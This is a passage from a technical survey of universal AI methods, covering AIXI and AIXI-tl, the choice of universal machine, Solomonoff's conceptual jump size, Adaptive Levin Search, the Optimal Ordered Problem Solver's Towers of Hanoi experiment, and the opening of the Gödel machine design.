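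AIXI accounts for the value of information because later actions in the formula can depend on earlier percepts. Opening the right box early loses a few francs, but it can improve all later choices.

AIXI learns in few cycles, but it ignores how long the computation in each cycle takes. Hutter's example is an encrypted message and its public key, the product of two large primes. The rule "factor the key, then decrypt" is a very short program, so AIXI needs little experience to learn it. Factoring the key may take longer than the age of the universe, but AIXI's formula does not include computation time.

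No program can compute AIXI's actions. Hutter wrote in 2003 that a program could still produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that even this is impossible in general. When two actions have the same value, the one with the higher estimate can keep changing forever. If an agent instead accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, a program's guesses at its actions do settle, though nobody can tell when they have.

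Schmidhuber suggests replacing $M$ in AIXI with the Speed Prior, which makes the predictions computable. But the agent still has to plan, and with two possible actions and two possible percepts in each cycle, the formula covers about a trillion different futures over a horizon of 20 cycles.

### AIXI-tl

One way to fit AIXI into a time limit is to consider only environment programs that are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most $t$ steps, and to evaluate the formula by brute force. Hutter finds the resulting agent uninteresting. In chess, it would be sure to outplay only opponents that also examine every line of play by brute force, and such opponents play poorly when given a reasonable amount of time.

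AIXI-tl searches among policies instead. A policy here is a program that reads the history and prints an action, along with an estimate $w$ of the future reward it would collect if it stayed in control. In each cycle, AIXI-tl takes the action printed by the policy with the highest estimate. A program that always printed a huge number would therefore be chosen every time, so AIXI-tl only accepts policies with a proof that their estimate never exceeds their true expected reward, calculated with AIXI's weights for the possible environments.

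The agent works as follows.

1. It goes through all strings of $L$ bits and keeps those that prove, for some program $p$, that $p$ never overestimates its own future reward. This is a proof enumeration like the one in Hutter search.

2. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits.

3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program on the history so far for up to $t$ steps. A program that doesn't finish gets an estimate of 0.

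4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate, receives the next percept and returns to step 3.

Programs with such proofs exist because expected reward can be approximated from below. A program can run possible environments for a limited time, add up the rewards found so far and print the total, which never exceeds the true value. The total approaches the true value as the program gets more time, so Hutter expects AIXI-tl to approach AIXI as $t$, $l$ and $L$ grow.

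The set-up checks $2^L$ strings, which takes time of order $L^2 \cdot 2^L$, and each cycle takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$. With $L = 60$, $l = 20$ and $t$ equal to a million steps, and ignoring the hidden constants, a computer that performs a billion steps a second takes about 17 minutes to choose each action. The set-up takes about 130,000 years, as long as four billion cycles. These limits are also very tight, since 60 bits are fewer than eight characters of text. Raising $l$ to 30 increases the time for each action to 12 days. Searching through proofs of 1,000 bits is as infeasible as it is for Hutter search. Hutter notes that the method behind his fastest algorithm could remove the factor $2^l$, but only by adding an even larger constant. AIXI-tl also uses the same slow procedure forever, whereas a Gödel machine could replace it with a provably better one.

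### Which rivals AIXI-tl matches

Hutter considered every program that has at most $l$ bits, takes at most $t$ steps per cycle and has a proof of at most $L$ bits that it never overestimates its reward. He proved that, for any history, AIXI-tl's estimate of its reward is at least as high as that of any such program. He therefore calls AIXI-tl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than these programs.

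AIXI-tl chooses the policy with the highest estimate, which may not be the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose policy $A$ prints "left" with an estimate of 3, and policy $B$ prints "right" with an estimate of 5. If their true expected rewards are 9 and 6, both estimates are valid, but AIXI-tl follows $B$ and does worse than it would have with $A$.

AIXI-tl can also lose reward by switching between policies. It may choose a policy that is sure to average a reward of 5 in the long run. If that policy prints a cautious estimate of 1 in the next cycle, AIXI-tl can switch to another with an estimate of 2 and a true expected reward of 2. The first policy's estimates apply to an agent that keeps following it, and AIXI-tl didn't. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that AIXI-tl collects at least as much reward as each rival would on its own.

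Hutter also points out that a policy may act well but need too long to justify its actions with a high estimate, or its proof may be longer than $L$ bits or not exist at all. He doubts that sophisticated behaviour ever arises without some kind of justification, but concedes that this justification may be hard to turn into a number. Policies also have to take over in the middle of each other's plans. A strong chess player may do badly when continuing someone else's game, so switching works best between games.

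### The choice of universal machine

The length of a program, and therefore its weight $2^{-l(q)}$, depends on the universal machine that runs it. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction. If another machine needs seven extra bits for every program, Hutter's bound on the number of mistakes for a deterministic sequence rises by about ten.

The choice of universal machine can matter a great deal for agents, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy $\pi$, they construct a universal machine that makes AIXI follow $\pi$ unless the expected future reward of doing so is very low. The resulting prior, which they call dogmatic, puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates.

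If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the punishing environment has 100 times the weight of the usual mixture, any departure from $\pi$ has an expected reward of at most $1/101$. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ as long as $\pi$ has an expected reward above 0.01. Experience cannot correct this, because the punishing environment and the usual mixture predict the same percepts until AIXI departs from $\pi$. If the task is to predict bits and $\pi$ gets every third one right, AIXI will do the same, even though tossing a coin would get half of them right.

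Programs for the ordinary machine need only seven extra bits to run on this machine. A predictor would recover after a few mistakes, but AIXI never takes the action that would reveal the error.

These results undermine the earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. Hutter had proved that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, even one that does nothing. For any two policies that act differently at some point, there is an environment that rewards one and punishes the other forever after that point.

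Shane Legg and Hutter also defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper bound on this measure. That is correct if the agent and the measure use the same machine, but if the machines differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXI-tl, the time-bounded version of AIXI, from taking any action.

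We can't simply reject these machines as contrived and use a "natural" one, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to define it by how easily universal machines simulate one another, but found that his method gives no answer. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine doesn't help much either, because the dogmatic machine for a simple policy $\pi$ meets that requirement, and someone still has to choose the reference machine.

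A more practical response is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds phases of exploration to AIXI. Its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a version whose actions a program can approximate in the limit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

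Leike and Hutter note that, to explore, BayesExp has to take actions that it calculates to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet its standard of optimality by entering a trap, such as hell in the heaven-and-hell example, because even the best policy earns little reward from there.

Hutter suggested in 2003 regarding AIXI as optimal by construction, as statisticians do with Bayesian solutions to gambling problems. On this view, anyone who accepts AIXI's prior should also accept the actions it chooses. Leike and Hutter reach a similar position, treating AIXI as a theory relative to a universal machine. Stronger optimality results still hold in restricted settings. For example, the agent learns to act optimally in a broad class of environments if it can recover from any mistake and its horizon keeps growing.

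### Recent work on agents with limited time

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) calls practical approximations to AIXI a key area of interest. According to *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the usual approach is to replace the set of all programs with a smaller class of models, and to sample promising futures with Monte Carlo tree search instead of examining them all. This makes the agent usable, but one can no longer claim that it handles every computable environment.

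Self-AIXI instead reduces the planning by predicting its own future actions from a weighted mixture of policies, so it only has to maximise over the next action. It still relies on a mixture that no program can compute exactly.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours reflective AIXI, which can reason about environments that contain agents like itself. Reflective AIXI has an anytime algorithm, which can return an answer whenever it is stopped and gives better answers in the long run. No one has shown that AIXI itself has such an algorithm, but the one for reflective AIXI comes with no bound on how long a good answer takes.

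*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts all the work an agent does, including reading observations, updating its beliefs and choosing what to compute. It measures a task's difficulty by how much more information the agent would need to reach a given level of performance within a fixed amount of work. Under this definition, a stored result can be valuable because it reduces the work needed for later decisions. AIXI's formula assigns no value to that reduction.

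An agent with limited time also has to decide when to stop thinking. Achille and Soatto treat each possible continuation of a search as a closed box that costs something to open and contains a solution of unknown value. Suppose opening a box costs \$5 and gives a 10% chance of a solution worth \$100. If the best solution so far is worth \$40, opening the box gains 10% of \$60 on average, or \$6, which is more than the cost. If the best so far is worth \$60, the average gain is only \$4 and the search should stop. The break-even value, here \$50, is the box's Gittins index. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest index and stop once the solution in hand is worth more than every remaining index.

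This rule is optimal only if the agent knows the chances in advance and the contents of each box are independent of the others. In a real search, one failed attempt often makes similar attempts less promising. Achille and Soatto therefore conclude that the solver needs a model that forecasts the value of further search.

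## The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which reuses earlier solutions

Universal search starts from scratch on every problem. Even after it finds a program that sorts a list, the next task that involves sorting takes as long as if it had never found one. People usually learn easy things first and build on them. Asymptotic theory ignores this advantage because experience changes only the constants, but those constants make universal search unusable. Several researchers therefore tried to shrink them by having the search learn from one task to the next. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) of 2002 does this with a guarantee that what it has learned never slows it down much.

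### Conceptual jump size

Solomonoff was planning such a machine in the 1970s. His notes *LevinSearch79* (1979) describe an ordered "training sequence" of problems, in which solutions to early problems help solve later ones. He developed the plan in a 1986 paper, *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, which derives its search method from a theorem about gambling.

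Suppose a gambling house offers several bets with the same prize, and each can be made only once. Bet A costs \$1 and wins with probability 10%, while bet B costs \$10 and wins with probability 50%. Trying A first and B only if A fails costs \$10 on average, compared with \$10.50 for the opposite order. In general, the cheapest way to win is to take the bets in order of probability of winning divided by cost, starting with the highest.

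In a search, each candidate solution corresponds to a bet, and the time $t$ to generate and test it corresponds to the bet's price. It is therefore best to test candidates in order of increasing $t/p$, where $p$ is a candidate's probability of being right. Nobody knows the times beforehand, so Solomonoff approximates this order with a limit on $t/p$ that doubles repeatedly. This amounts to universal search with a general prior in place of $2^{-l}$.

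The ratio $t/p$ for the right candidate determines how long the search takes, up to a small factor. In *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Grace Solomonoff quotes Ray Solomonoff's 1997 explanation that he named this ratio "Conceptual Jump Size" by analogy with human problem solving.

A good training sequence replaces one large jump with several small ones. Suppose a task needs a 60-bit program that takes a thousandth of a second to test. The jump size is $2^{60}/1000$ seconds, or about 37 million years. If a teacher finds five easier tasks that lead up to it, so that each solution adds only 10 bits to the one before, each of the six jumps is about one second. In 1979 Solomonoff hoped to keep the steps to around 10 bits, or perhaps 20.

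A teacher who knows a solution can calculate its jump size before the machine starts. If the jump size is too large, the teacher can insert an easier problem, supply a faster subroutine or assign a short code to a common sequence of operations.

The machine must also update its probabilities after each success. In one of Solomonoff's examples, it learns arithmetic notation from lines such as "35, 41, + : 76". It has seven symbols, three for the items to the left of the colon and four for the arithmetic operations. The program "first item, second item, add" has three symbols, so its initial probability is $1/7^3 = 1/343$. After many examples, the machine's probabilities reflect that nearly all successful programs start with the first item and then the second, and that the plus sign goes with addition. The probability of the right program is then close to 1.

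For harder problems, Solomonoff proposed finding a shorter joint description of the old data and the new solution, and spending about as much time on this as on solving the problem. A human operator would find these descriptions until the machine had learned enough to take over. By 1986 he had programmed very little of the system, apart from a routine that compresses text. In an abstract for a 2002 workshop, he warned that for some versions of the search, designing a training sequence can become as difficult as teaching people.

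### Searching for simple neural networks

Schmidhuber ran some of the early experiments with searches of this kind. In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), he looked for neural networks that a short program can describe. A neural network computes its output from its input using adjustable numbers called weights, which programmers normally find by making many small corrections.

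One task was to count the 1s in a string of 100 bits, with only three strings as training examples. A network that multiplies each bit by a weight and adds up the results counts correctly if all 100 weights equal 1. But three examples give three equations for 100 unknowns, so infinitely many sets of weights fit. Training by the usual small corrections never changes the weight of a bit that is 0 in all three examples, so the network will probably miscount new strings.

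Searching for a short program that writes the weights avoids this problem. "Write 1 a hundred times" is much shorter than a list of 100 unrelated numbers, so the search reaches it early, and the resulting network counts correctly on all $2^{100}$ possible inputs. cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs*, part of a project that rebuilds classic experiments in small programs, runs a search on the same task, ordered by program length plus the logarithm of running time. Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020) published a Python version of the 1997 experiments.

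The method depends on the right weights having a short description. In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber changed how the weights are described, specifying them by the strengths of a few waves. A hundred equal weights then need only one number, and smoothly varying weights need only a few.

### Adaptive Levin Search

These network searches still treated each task separately. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) presented Adaptive Levin Search, which carries experience over to the next task. Whenever universal search finds a program that works, the method raises that program's probability by an amount that depends on a fixed learning rate, and lowers the probabilities of the alternatives. A restricted version solved tasks in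 which an agent sees only part of its surroundings. Schmidhuber says traditional learning algorithms could not solve these tasks.

A simple form of the rule moves half of the total probability to each successful program. A solver with a prior probability of $2^{-20}$ has a probability of at least $1/2$ after it succeeds. If it also solves the next task, the new search is about half a million times shorter.

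But each success halves the probability of every other program. Suppose ten different programs have solved the first ten tasks, and task 11 needs another one. Its probability is now 1,024 times smaller than at the beginning, so a search that would have taken an hour takes six weeks. Schmidhuber calls this overfitting, meaning the method adapts too closely to the tasks it has already seen. Each search makes the best use of the current probabilities, but the changes to them aren't guaranteed to be good. The rule for updating them is also fixed, so the system can't learn a better one.

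### The OOPS loop

OOPS keeps successful programs instead of adjusting probabilities after each success. It stores each one in memory that later programs can read but not change. Schmidhuber calls this freezing. Later programs can call the frozen code, or copy it into ordinary memory and run an edited version.

Suppose OOPS has a program that solves tasks 1 to $n-1$ and now receives task $n$. To find a program that solves all $n$ tasks, it proceeds as follows.

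1. It sets a small time limit $T$.

2. It spends up to $T/2$ on the most recent successful program and its continuations, which begin with that program's code and add further instructions. It tests them only on task $n$.

3. It spends up to $T/2$ on fresh programs, which can begin in any way and may use the frozen code. It tests these on all tasks from 1 to $n$.

4. If neither search succeeds, it doubles $T$ and returns to step 2. Otherwise it freezes the new code and moves on to task $n+1$.

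Both searches divide their time according to the programs' probabilities, as universal search does. If the user wants only a solution to task $n$, and not one program for all tasks, fresh programs also need to be tested only on task $n$.

OOPS does not need to test continuations on the old tasks because of how it builds programs. It runs each instruction as soon as it has chosen it, and adds another only when execution reaches the end of the code so far. The frozen program solved tasks 1 to $n-1$ without needing any instructions beyond its end, so a longer version behaves the same way on those tasks and stops before reaching the added code. On task $n$, the new instructions have an effect only if execution runs past the old end.

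This can save a lot of testing. If there are 30 tasks and a program takes a second on each, testing a fresh program takes 30 seconds, compared with one second for a continuation. But continuations keep all the old code, however clumsy, so OOPS always searches for fresh programs as well. Even after it has found the best possible program for all future tasks, it keeps looking for a faster one. Schmidhuber calculates that this wastes at most three quarters of the remaining time.

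Unlike the updates in Adaptive Levin Search, freezing code doesn't lower the probability of any other program, because the instructions for running frozen programs are available from the start. The instruction "run frozen program number 3", for example, causes an error until such a program exists. After that, programs containing the instruction can run further and perhaps succeed.

The benefit of reusing code shrinks as the collection grows, because a program has to specify which piece of old code to use. If all the frozen programs are equally likely, picking one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which makes the search about 1,000 times longer. Schmidhuber therefore expects that much of what OOPS learns will be about how to find and use its earlier code.

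### Programs that change the search

In ordinary universal search, the probability of a program is fixed before the search starts. In OOPS, the first part of a program can change the probabilities of the instructions that follow. If a program consists of instructions $q_1, \dots, q_m$, its probability is

$$P(q_1 \dots q_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P_i(q_i \mid s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the state of the memory when OOPS chooses instruction $i$. That state includes a table of probabilities, which earlier instructions may have rewritten.

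A long program can thus have a high probability. Suppose there are 100 equally likely instructions. A program of ten instructions normally has probability $100^{-10} = 10^{-20}$. If its first two instructions change the table so that each of the other eight has probability $1/5$, the program's probability rises to about $2.6 \cdot 10^{-10}$.

Such an opening is in effect a new search method for the rest of the program. OOPS tries many such openings, as it does other code, and spends time on each according to its probability. Schmidhuber calls this metasearching. OOPS can discover rules for changing probabilities, while Adaptive Levin Search has one built-in rule.

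### Restoring memory

Real computers, unlike universal Turing machines, have limited storage. Every program that OOPS tests changes the contents of memory, so OOPS has to undo those changes before testing the next one.

The solver arranges all programs in a tree, with a branch for each possible next instruction, and explores it depth-first using a procedure called Try. The procedure follows a branch until the program succeeds, causes an error or uses up its time, which is the limit $T$ multiplied by the probability of the code so far. It then goes back to the most recent choice that still has an untested alternative.

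Before an instruction changes a memory cell, Try saves the cell's old value on a stack. When Try backtracks, it restores the saved values from the stack. If several programs have the same beginning, Try does not rerun it for each program, because it returns to the state just after the shared part.

OOPS saves and restores only the memory cells that a program changes, which takes at most about as long as making the changes. In the experiment below, it had up to 3,000 memory cells per task and tested about 94 billion partial programs with 345 billion instructions, an average of fewer than four instructions per test. Copying all 3,000 cells before each test would have taken far longer than running the programs.

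### Where the factor of 8 comes from

Schmidhuber's main result is that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal for the current task. Suppose a program solves the task in $k$ steps and has probability $P$, given all the code frozen so far. A perfectly bias-optimal search takes at most $k/P$ steps. By Schmidhuber's count, OOPS takes at most $8k/P$, where the 8 is the product of three factors of 2.

- OOPS divides its time between continuations and fresh programs, so the search that finds the solver gets only half.
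- It doesn't know the right time limit in advance and has to double it repeatedly.
- Restoring memory can take as long as running the programs.

In the worst case, doubling slows the search by a factor of 4, as in the bound of $2^{l+2} \cdot t$ for universal search. The total factor is then 16 instead of 8, which makes little practical difference. Schmidhuber also leaves out the time spent on timing and task switching, and expects the total slowdown on an ordinary computer to stay below a factor of about 100.

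For fresh programs that have to solve all the tasks, $k$ is the total time over all of them. The theorem also does not determine how large $P$ is. OOPS is faster than plain universal search only if the frozen code makes some solver much more probable. If the old code is useless, OOPS is still slower than a perfectly bias-optimal search with the same initial probabilities by at most the same small factor.

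In the first technical report, from 2002, Schmidhuber called OOPS "in a quite pragmatic sense" the fastest general way of solving one task after another. In the 2004 journal version, he more carefully called it "in a certain sense time-optimal".

### The Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and $n$ disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks and over a billion for 30.

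A short recursive program generates all these solutions. To move $n$ disks, it moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the $n-1$ disks onto it. Schmidhuber reports that earlier learning programs had solved the puzzle for up to five disks. Planning programs, which search through sequences of moves, tended to fail above 15. A search through programs can do better, because the program's length stays the same even as the number of moves grows exponentially.

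OOPS started with 71 instructions in a language modelled on FORTH, a very compact programming language. Three were specific to the puzzle. One moved a disk and the other two exchanged the roles of pegs. After a week on a personal computer, the search had not solved the puzzle for more than three disks.

Schmidhuber then added two instructions and put 30 easier tasks before the 30 Hanoi tasks. In task $n$, the program had to write $k$ ones followed by $k$ twos, for every $k$ up to $n$. This can also be done recursively, by writing a 1, doing the same for $k-1$, and then writing a 2. The computer performed between one and two million steps a second.

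| Time since the start | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 1 one, 1 two | A program of two instructions that works only for this case |
| 10 seconds to 1 hour | Up to 5 ones and twos | Four continuations, for a total of 26 instructions |
| 0.3 days | Up to 6 ones and twos | A fresh program of five instructions that works for every $n$ |
| Under a second later | Up to 30 ones and twos, then 1 disk | The same program, then a single instruction for the disk |
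| Over a day | Up to 2 disks | A fresh program of eight instructions |
| About 3 days | Up to 3 disks | A fresh program of ten instructions that works for any number of disks |
| About 4 days | Up to 30 disks | The same program |

For six ones followed by six twos, finding a new program and testing it on all six tasks was quicker than extending the 26 instructions again. Most of the fourth day went into running the Hanoi solver rather than searching. The 30-disk puzzle alone took 33 billion steps, about 5% of all the steps in the experiment.

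### How the earlier solution helped

The final program was

`c3 dec boostq defnp c4 calltp c3 c5 calltp endnp`

The last seven instructions build the recursive Hanoi procedure, while the first three change the search. The instruction `c3` produces the number 3, `dec` reduces it to 2, and `boostq` raises the probability of every instruction that occurs in frozen program number 2. That program, `defnp c1 calltp c2 endnp`, is the general solver for ones and twos. The Hanoi procedure also needs `defnp`, `calltp` and `endnp`, which set up a recursion.

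We can calculate the solver's probability to see how much this helped. Each of the 73 instructions starts with a weight of 1, and each boost adds 73 to an instruction's weight. Schmidhuber had boosted six instructions by hand, so the total weight was $73 + 6 \cdot 73 = 511$. All three opening instructions were among the six, so each had a probability of $74/511$, or about 14%.

The opening boosts another five instructions, which brings the total weight to 876. Each of the seven remaining instructions in the program then has probability $74/876$, so the whole program has probability

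$$\left(\frac{74}{511}\right)^3 \left(\frac{74}{876}\right)^7 \approx 9.3 \cdot 10^{-11}.$$

Without the opening, only `c3`, `c4` and `c5` have boosted weights, and the seven instructions that build the procedure have probability

$$\left(\frac{74}{511}\right)^3 \left(\frac{1}{511}\right)^4 \approx 4.5 \cdot 10^{-14}.$$

The earlier solution therefore made the solver about 2,100 times more probable, even though using it took three extra instructions. Schmidhuber rounds this to a speed-up of "1000 or so" and estimates that the direct search would have taken several years.

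### What Schmidhuber supplied

The experiment shows that OOPS can benefit from an earlier task, but Schmidhuber's own settings helped a great deal. He boosted `c3`, `c4` and `c5` because they produce the numbers that stand for the three Hanoi instructions. He also boosted two simple arithmetic instructions, and he boosted `boostq` because he expected old code to be useful again.

Without these boosts, the total weight would have started at 73, and the ten-instruction program would have had probability

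$$\left(\frac{1}{73}\right)^3 \left(\frac{74}{438}\right)^4 \left(\frac{1}{438}\right)^3 \approx 2.5 \cdot 10^{-17}.$$

Opening with `c2 boostq` does the same with one fewer instruction and raises the probability to $1.8 \cdot 10^{-15}$. But the seven-instruction procedure on its own would have had a probability of $(1/73)^7 \approx 9 \cdot 10^{-14}$, 50 times higher. So with equal starting probabilities, boosting the old solution's instructions would have been slower than searching for the procedure directly. The speed-up depended on both the earlier solution and the hand-set probabilities.

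Much of the solution was also built into the language. Schmidhuber had written `defnp`, `calltp` and `endnp` himself as parts for procedures that call themselves on ever smaller problems, and both general solvers consist mainly of these parts. He also represented each peg by a number and gave the program the number of disks, which he acknowledges is substantial prior knowledge.

He calculates that a language with only the seven necessary instructions would give the Hanoi procedure a probability of $(1/7)^7 \approx 1.2 \cdot 10^{-6}$, which is 13,000 times the probability the solver had in the experiment. OOPS could then solve the ten-disk puzzle in under an hour without any easier tasks, so a better choice of language would have helped more than the 30 training tasks did. However, such a language cannot express every program.

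*Gigamachine* (2017), which describes a later incremental learner in Solomonoff's tradition, treats this kind of bias as unavoidable. It recommends a language with as many suitable built-in operations as possible, because a system would take a long time to discover them itself.

### The order of the tasks

OOPS doesn't generate easier tasks for itself. Given only the 30-disk puzzle, it wouldn't freeze a solution for three disks along the way. Schmidhuber chose the ones-and-twos task after the direct attempt had failed, because it teaches recursion. Someone who doesn't know what the solution looks like would find it harder to choose such a task.

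Schmidhuber notes that solving a badly designed sequence of tasks may take longer than solving the final task on its own. Even in his own sequence, only some of the earlier work was useful. The general solver for ones and twos did not use the programs for the first five cases, and the Hanoi solver is the only example of work on one kind of task helping with another.

Physics also limits how large a conceptual jump a new task can require. Schmidhuber considers a computer with the mass of the sun that runs as fast as physics allows. In one minute, it might find an additional 200-bit program that takes $10^{20}$ steps to run. Finding a 300-bit program with the same running time would take $2^{100}$ times longer. Even on the best possible hardware, each solution can therefore add only a modest amount of new code to the earlier ones.

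### Worlds without a reset

OOPS has to restore the original situation after every failed test. This is easy in a simulation, where the state of the world is stored in computer memory. A real robot that has knocked over a glass can't undo it, and Schmidhuber says that OOPS loses part of its theoretical foundation in such cases.

Schmidhuber outlines a version for agents that uses two copies of OOPS. In each cycle, the first spends a fixed time searching for a program that better predicts the agent's observations. The second then searches for a plan that earns a high reward according to those predictions. The agent tests plans only inside this model, then carries out the first action of the best one. This version also addresses the problem of the two boxes of Swiss francs, since it acts on predictions and not just on what has worked before. But the quality of its plans depends on the accuracy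 of its model, and Schmidhuber grants that it isn't necessarily the best use of limited time.

### The no-free-lunch objection

David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems of 1997 show that if all possible problems are equally likely, no search method does better than any other on average. Solving one problem then gives no information about the next, which seems to rule out any general benefit from experience.

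A simple count shows why. Suppose the solution to a new task is a random string of 100 bits. OOPS benefits from an old solution only if a program much shorter than 100 bits turns it into the new one. There are fewer than $2^{90}$ programs shorter than 90 bits, and each produces at most one string from the old solution. So these programs can produce fewer than one in 1,000 of the $2^{100}$ possible solutions, whatever the old solution was.

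Schmidhuber accepts the mathematics but thinks it has little bearing on real tasks. The theorems assume that every problem in a finite set is equally likely, and no uniform distribution exists for infinitely many problems. More importantly, people rarely work on problems drawn at random. Teachers choose exercises with similar solutions, and an engineer who improves a design faces nearly the same problem as before. In his 1994 report *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, he had already argued that the problems people regard as typical are very unusual among all well-defined problems. He suggested that this may be because a short program runs the real world.

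This is a good answer to the claim that learning from earlier tasks can't work, but it doesn't show that a particular sequence of tasks has enough in common for OOPS to exploit. That depends on the language as well as the tasks, because the connection between two solutions must have a short program in that language. In the Hanoi experiment, the connection took three instructions, all of which Schmidhuber had made more probable by hand. If there is no useful connection, OOPS is slower than starting from scratch by only a small factor.

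### Later applications and reimplementations

In 2004 Schmidhuber, Viktor Zhumatiy and Matteo Gagliolo were applying OOPS to the movements of simulated robots. Some of the robots' instructions, such as stretching an arm until it touches something, take far longer than a step of calculation, so the search has to balance time spent acting against time spent computing. Practical uses of this family of methods have remained rare. Grace Solomonoff writes that people haven't applied universal search much to real problems.

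cybertronai's *oops-towers-of-hanoi* is a small reimplementation of the Hanoi experiment. It has only four instructions: move a disk (`M`), swap the destination and the spare peg (`SD`), swap the source and the spare peg (`SA`), and call the most recently frozen program (`C`). After examining 3,232 candidates for three disks, it finds

`SD C SD M SA C`

The first `SD` makes the spare peg the destination, and `C` moves all but the largest disk there. The second `SD` restores the original destination, and `M` moves the largest disk to it. Then `SA` makes the spare peg the source, and `C` moves the other disks on top of the largest one. For each additional disk, the program freezes another copy of this code, which calls the copy before it. The same six instructions therefore solve the puzzle for any larger number of disks, and cybertronai checked this for up to 15 disks.

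Without calls to frozen code, the three-disk program would need about 21 instructions, and there are more than four trillion programs of that length. cybertronai didn't run this comparison, but it illustrates how much reuse can shorten the search.

The reimplementation leaves out much of OOPS. It tries the last successful program on the new task and then goes through new programs in order of length, without continuations, divided time or instructions that change probabilities. It therefore doesn't test the guarantee of 8-bias-optimality. The design of its language also helps the search, as it did in Schmidhuber's experiment. The interpreter automatically restores the roles of the pegs after each call. According to cybertronai, the search would otherwise find a different program for each number of disks.

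## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself when it has a proof

Every design described so far has some outer procedure that never changes. OOPS can discover better ways to search, but it always gives half its time to fresh programs. Hutter search enumerates proofs by brute force, even when a cleverer order would be much faster. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program with no such fixed part. It can rewrite any of its own code, including the code that searches for rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed a formula that refers to itself.

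### A goal that counts computing time

Asymptotic guarantees ignore constant slowdowns, which Schmidhuber puts at typically far more than $10^{1000}$ for universal search and Hutter search. The Gödel machine instead tries to maximise a utility function. A typical one is

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right],$$

where $s$ is the entire content of the machine's memory, $Env$ is the state of its surroundings, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the last step of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ is the expected value under $\mu$, the probability distribution that governs the environment. The designer may not know $\mu$, only a set $M$ of distributions that contains it.

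A search of a billion steps takes up a billion steps of the machine's lifetime, so a large constant now lowers the score. In Schmidhuber's example, the task is to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the reward is $1/t$, where $t$ is the time the machine takes to produce and verify a proof. A machine that is a thousand times slower gets a thousandth of the reward, even if both machines are asymptotically optimal.

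If the task is to find a short round trip through a large network by a deadline, the reward can be 1 divided by the length of the best trip so far. Other utility functions could measure the worst-case reward instead of the average, or the reward per hour.

A proof can also replace an impractical test. A robot can't spend its whole life trying one way of behaving and then try another, but checking a proof about its behaviour usually takes a tiny fraction of a lifetime.

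### The parts of the machine

At step 1, the memory contains a solver, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, such as a standard learning algorithm or AIXI-tl. The proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for a program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, and a proof that this program would improve the machine.

The axioms have to describe everything that affects the machine's utility:

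- Hardware axioms specify how each instruction changes the memory. One might state that the instruction pointer goes up by 1 at each step unless the program jumps.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and the value of certain inputs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever bits 17 and 18 of the memory are both 1.
- Environment axioms state what the designer knows about the surroundings.
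- Standard mathematical axioms cover arithmetic, probability and operations on strings.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of the memory at step 1, including the machine's own code.
- Utility axioms define $u$.

A program can contain a full description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions of descriptions. The Gödel machine can use the same trick that programmers have long used to write programs that print their own code.

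In a lecture, Schmidhuber explains that any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine with the right software, and that a Gödel machine can't compute anything a Turing machine can't. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), he adds that the hardware could also be a neural network with feedback connections, whose initial software is a pattern of activity.

### One rewrite from search to execution

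The searcher doesn't write proofs directly. It tests proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs, and gives them a few special instructions.

1. The searcher starts a proof technique with an empty proof and an empty scratch area. The technique can read the whole memory, including the code of the searcher that is running it.

2. The technique writes a new program in the scratch area. The instruction `set-switchprog` makes this program the current candidate.

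3. The technique builds a proof line by line. `get-axiom` adds an axiom, and `apply-rule` adds a line that follows from two earlier lines. If the rule doesn't apply to those lines, the searcher stops the technique. A technique therefore can't write an invalid step.

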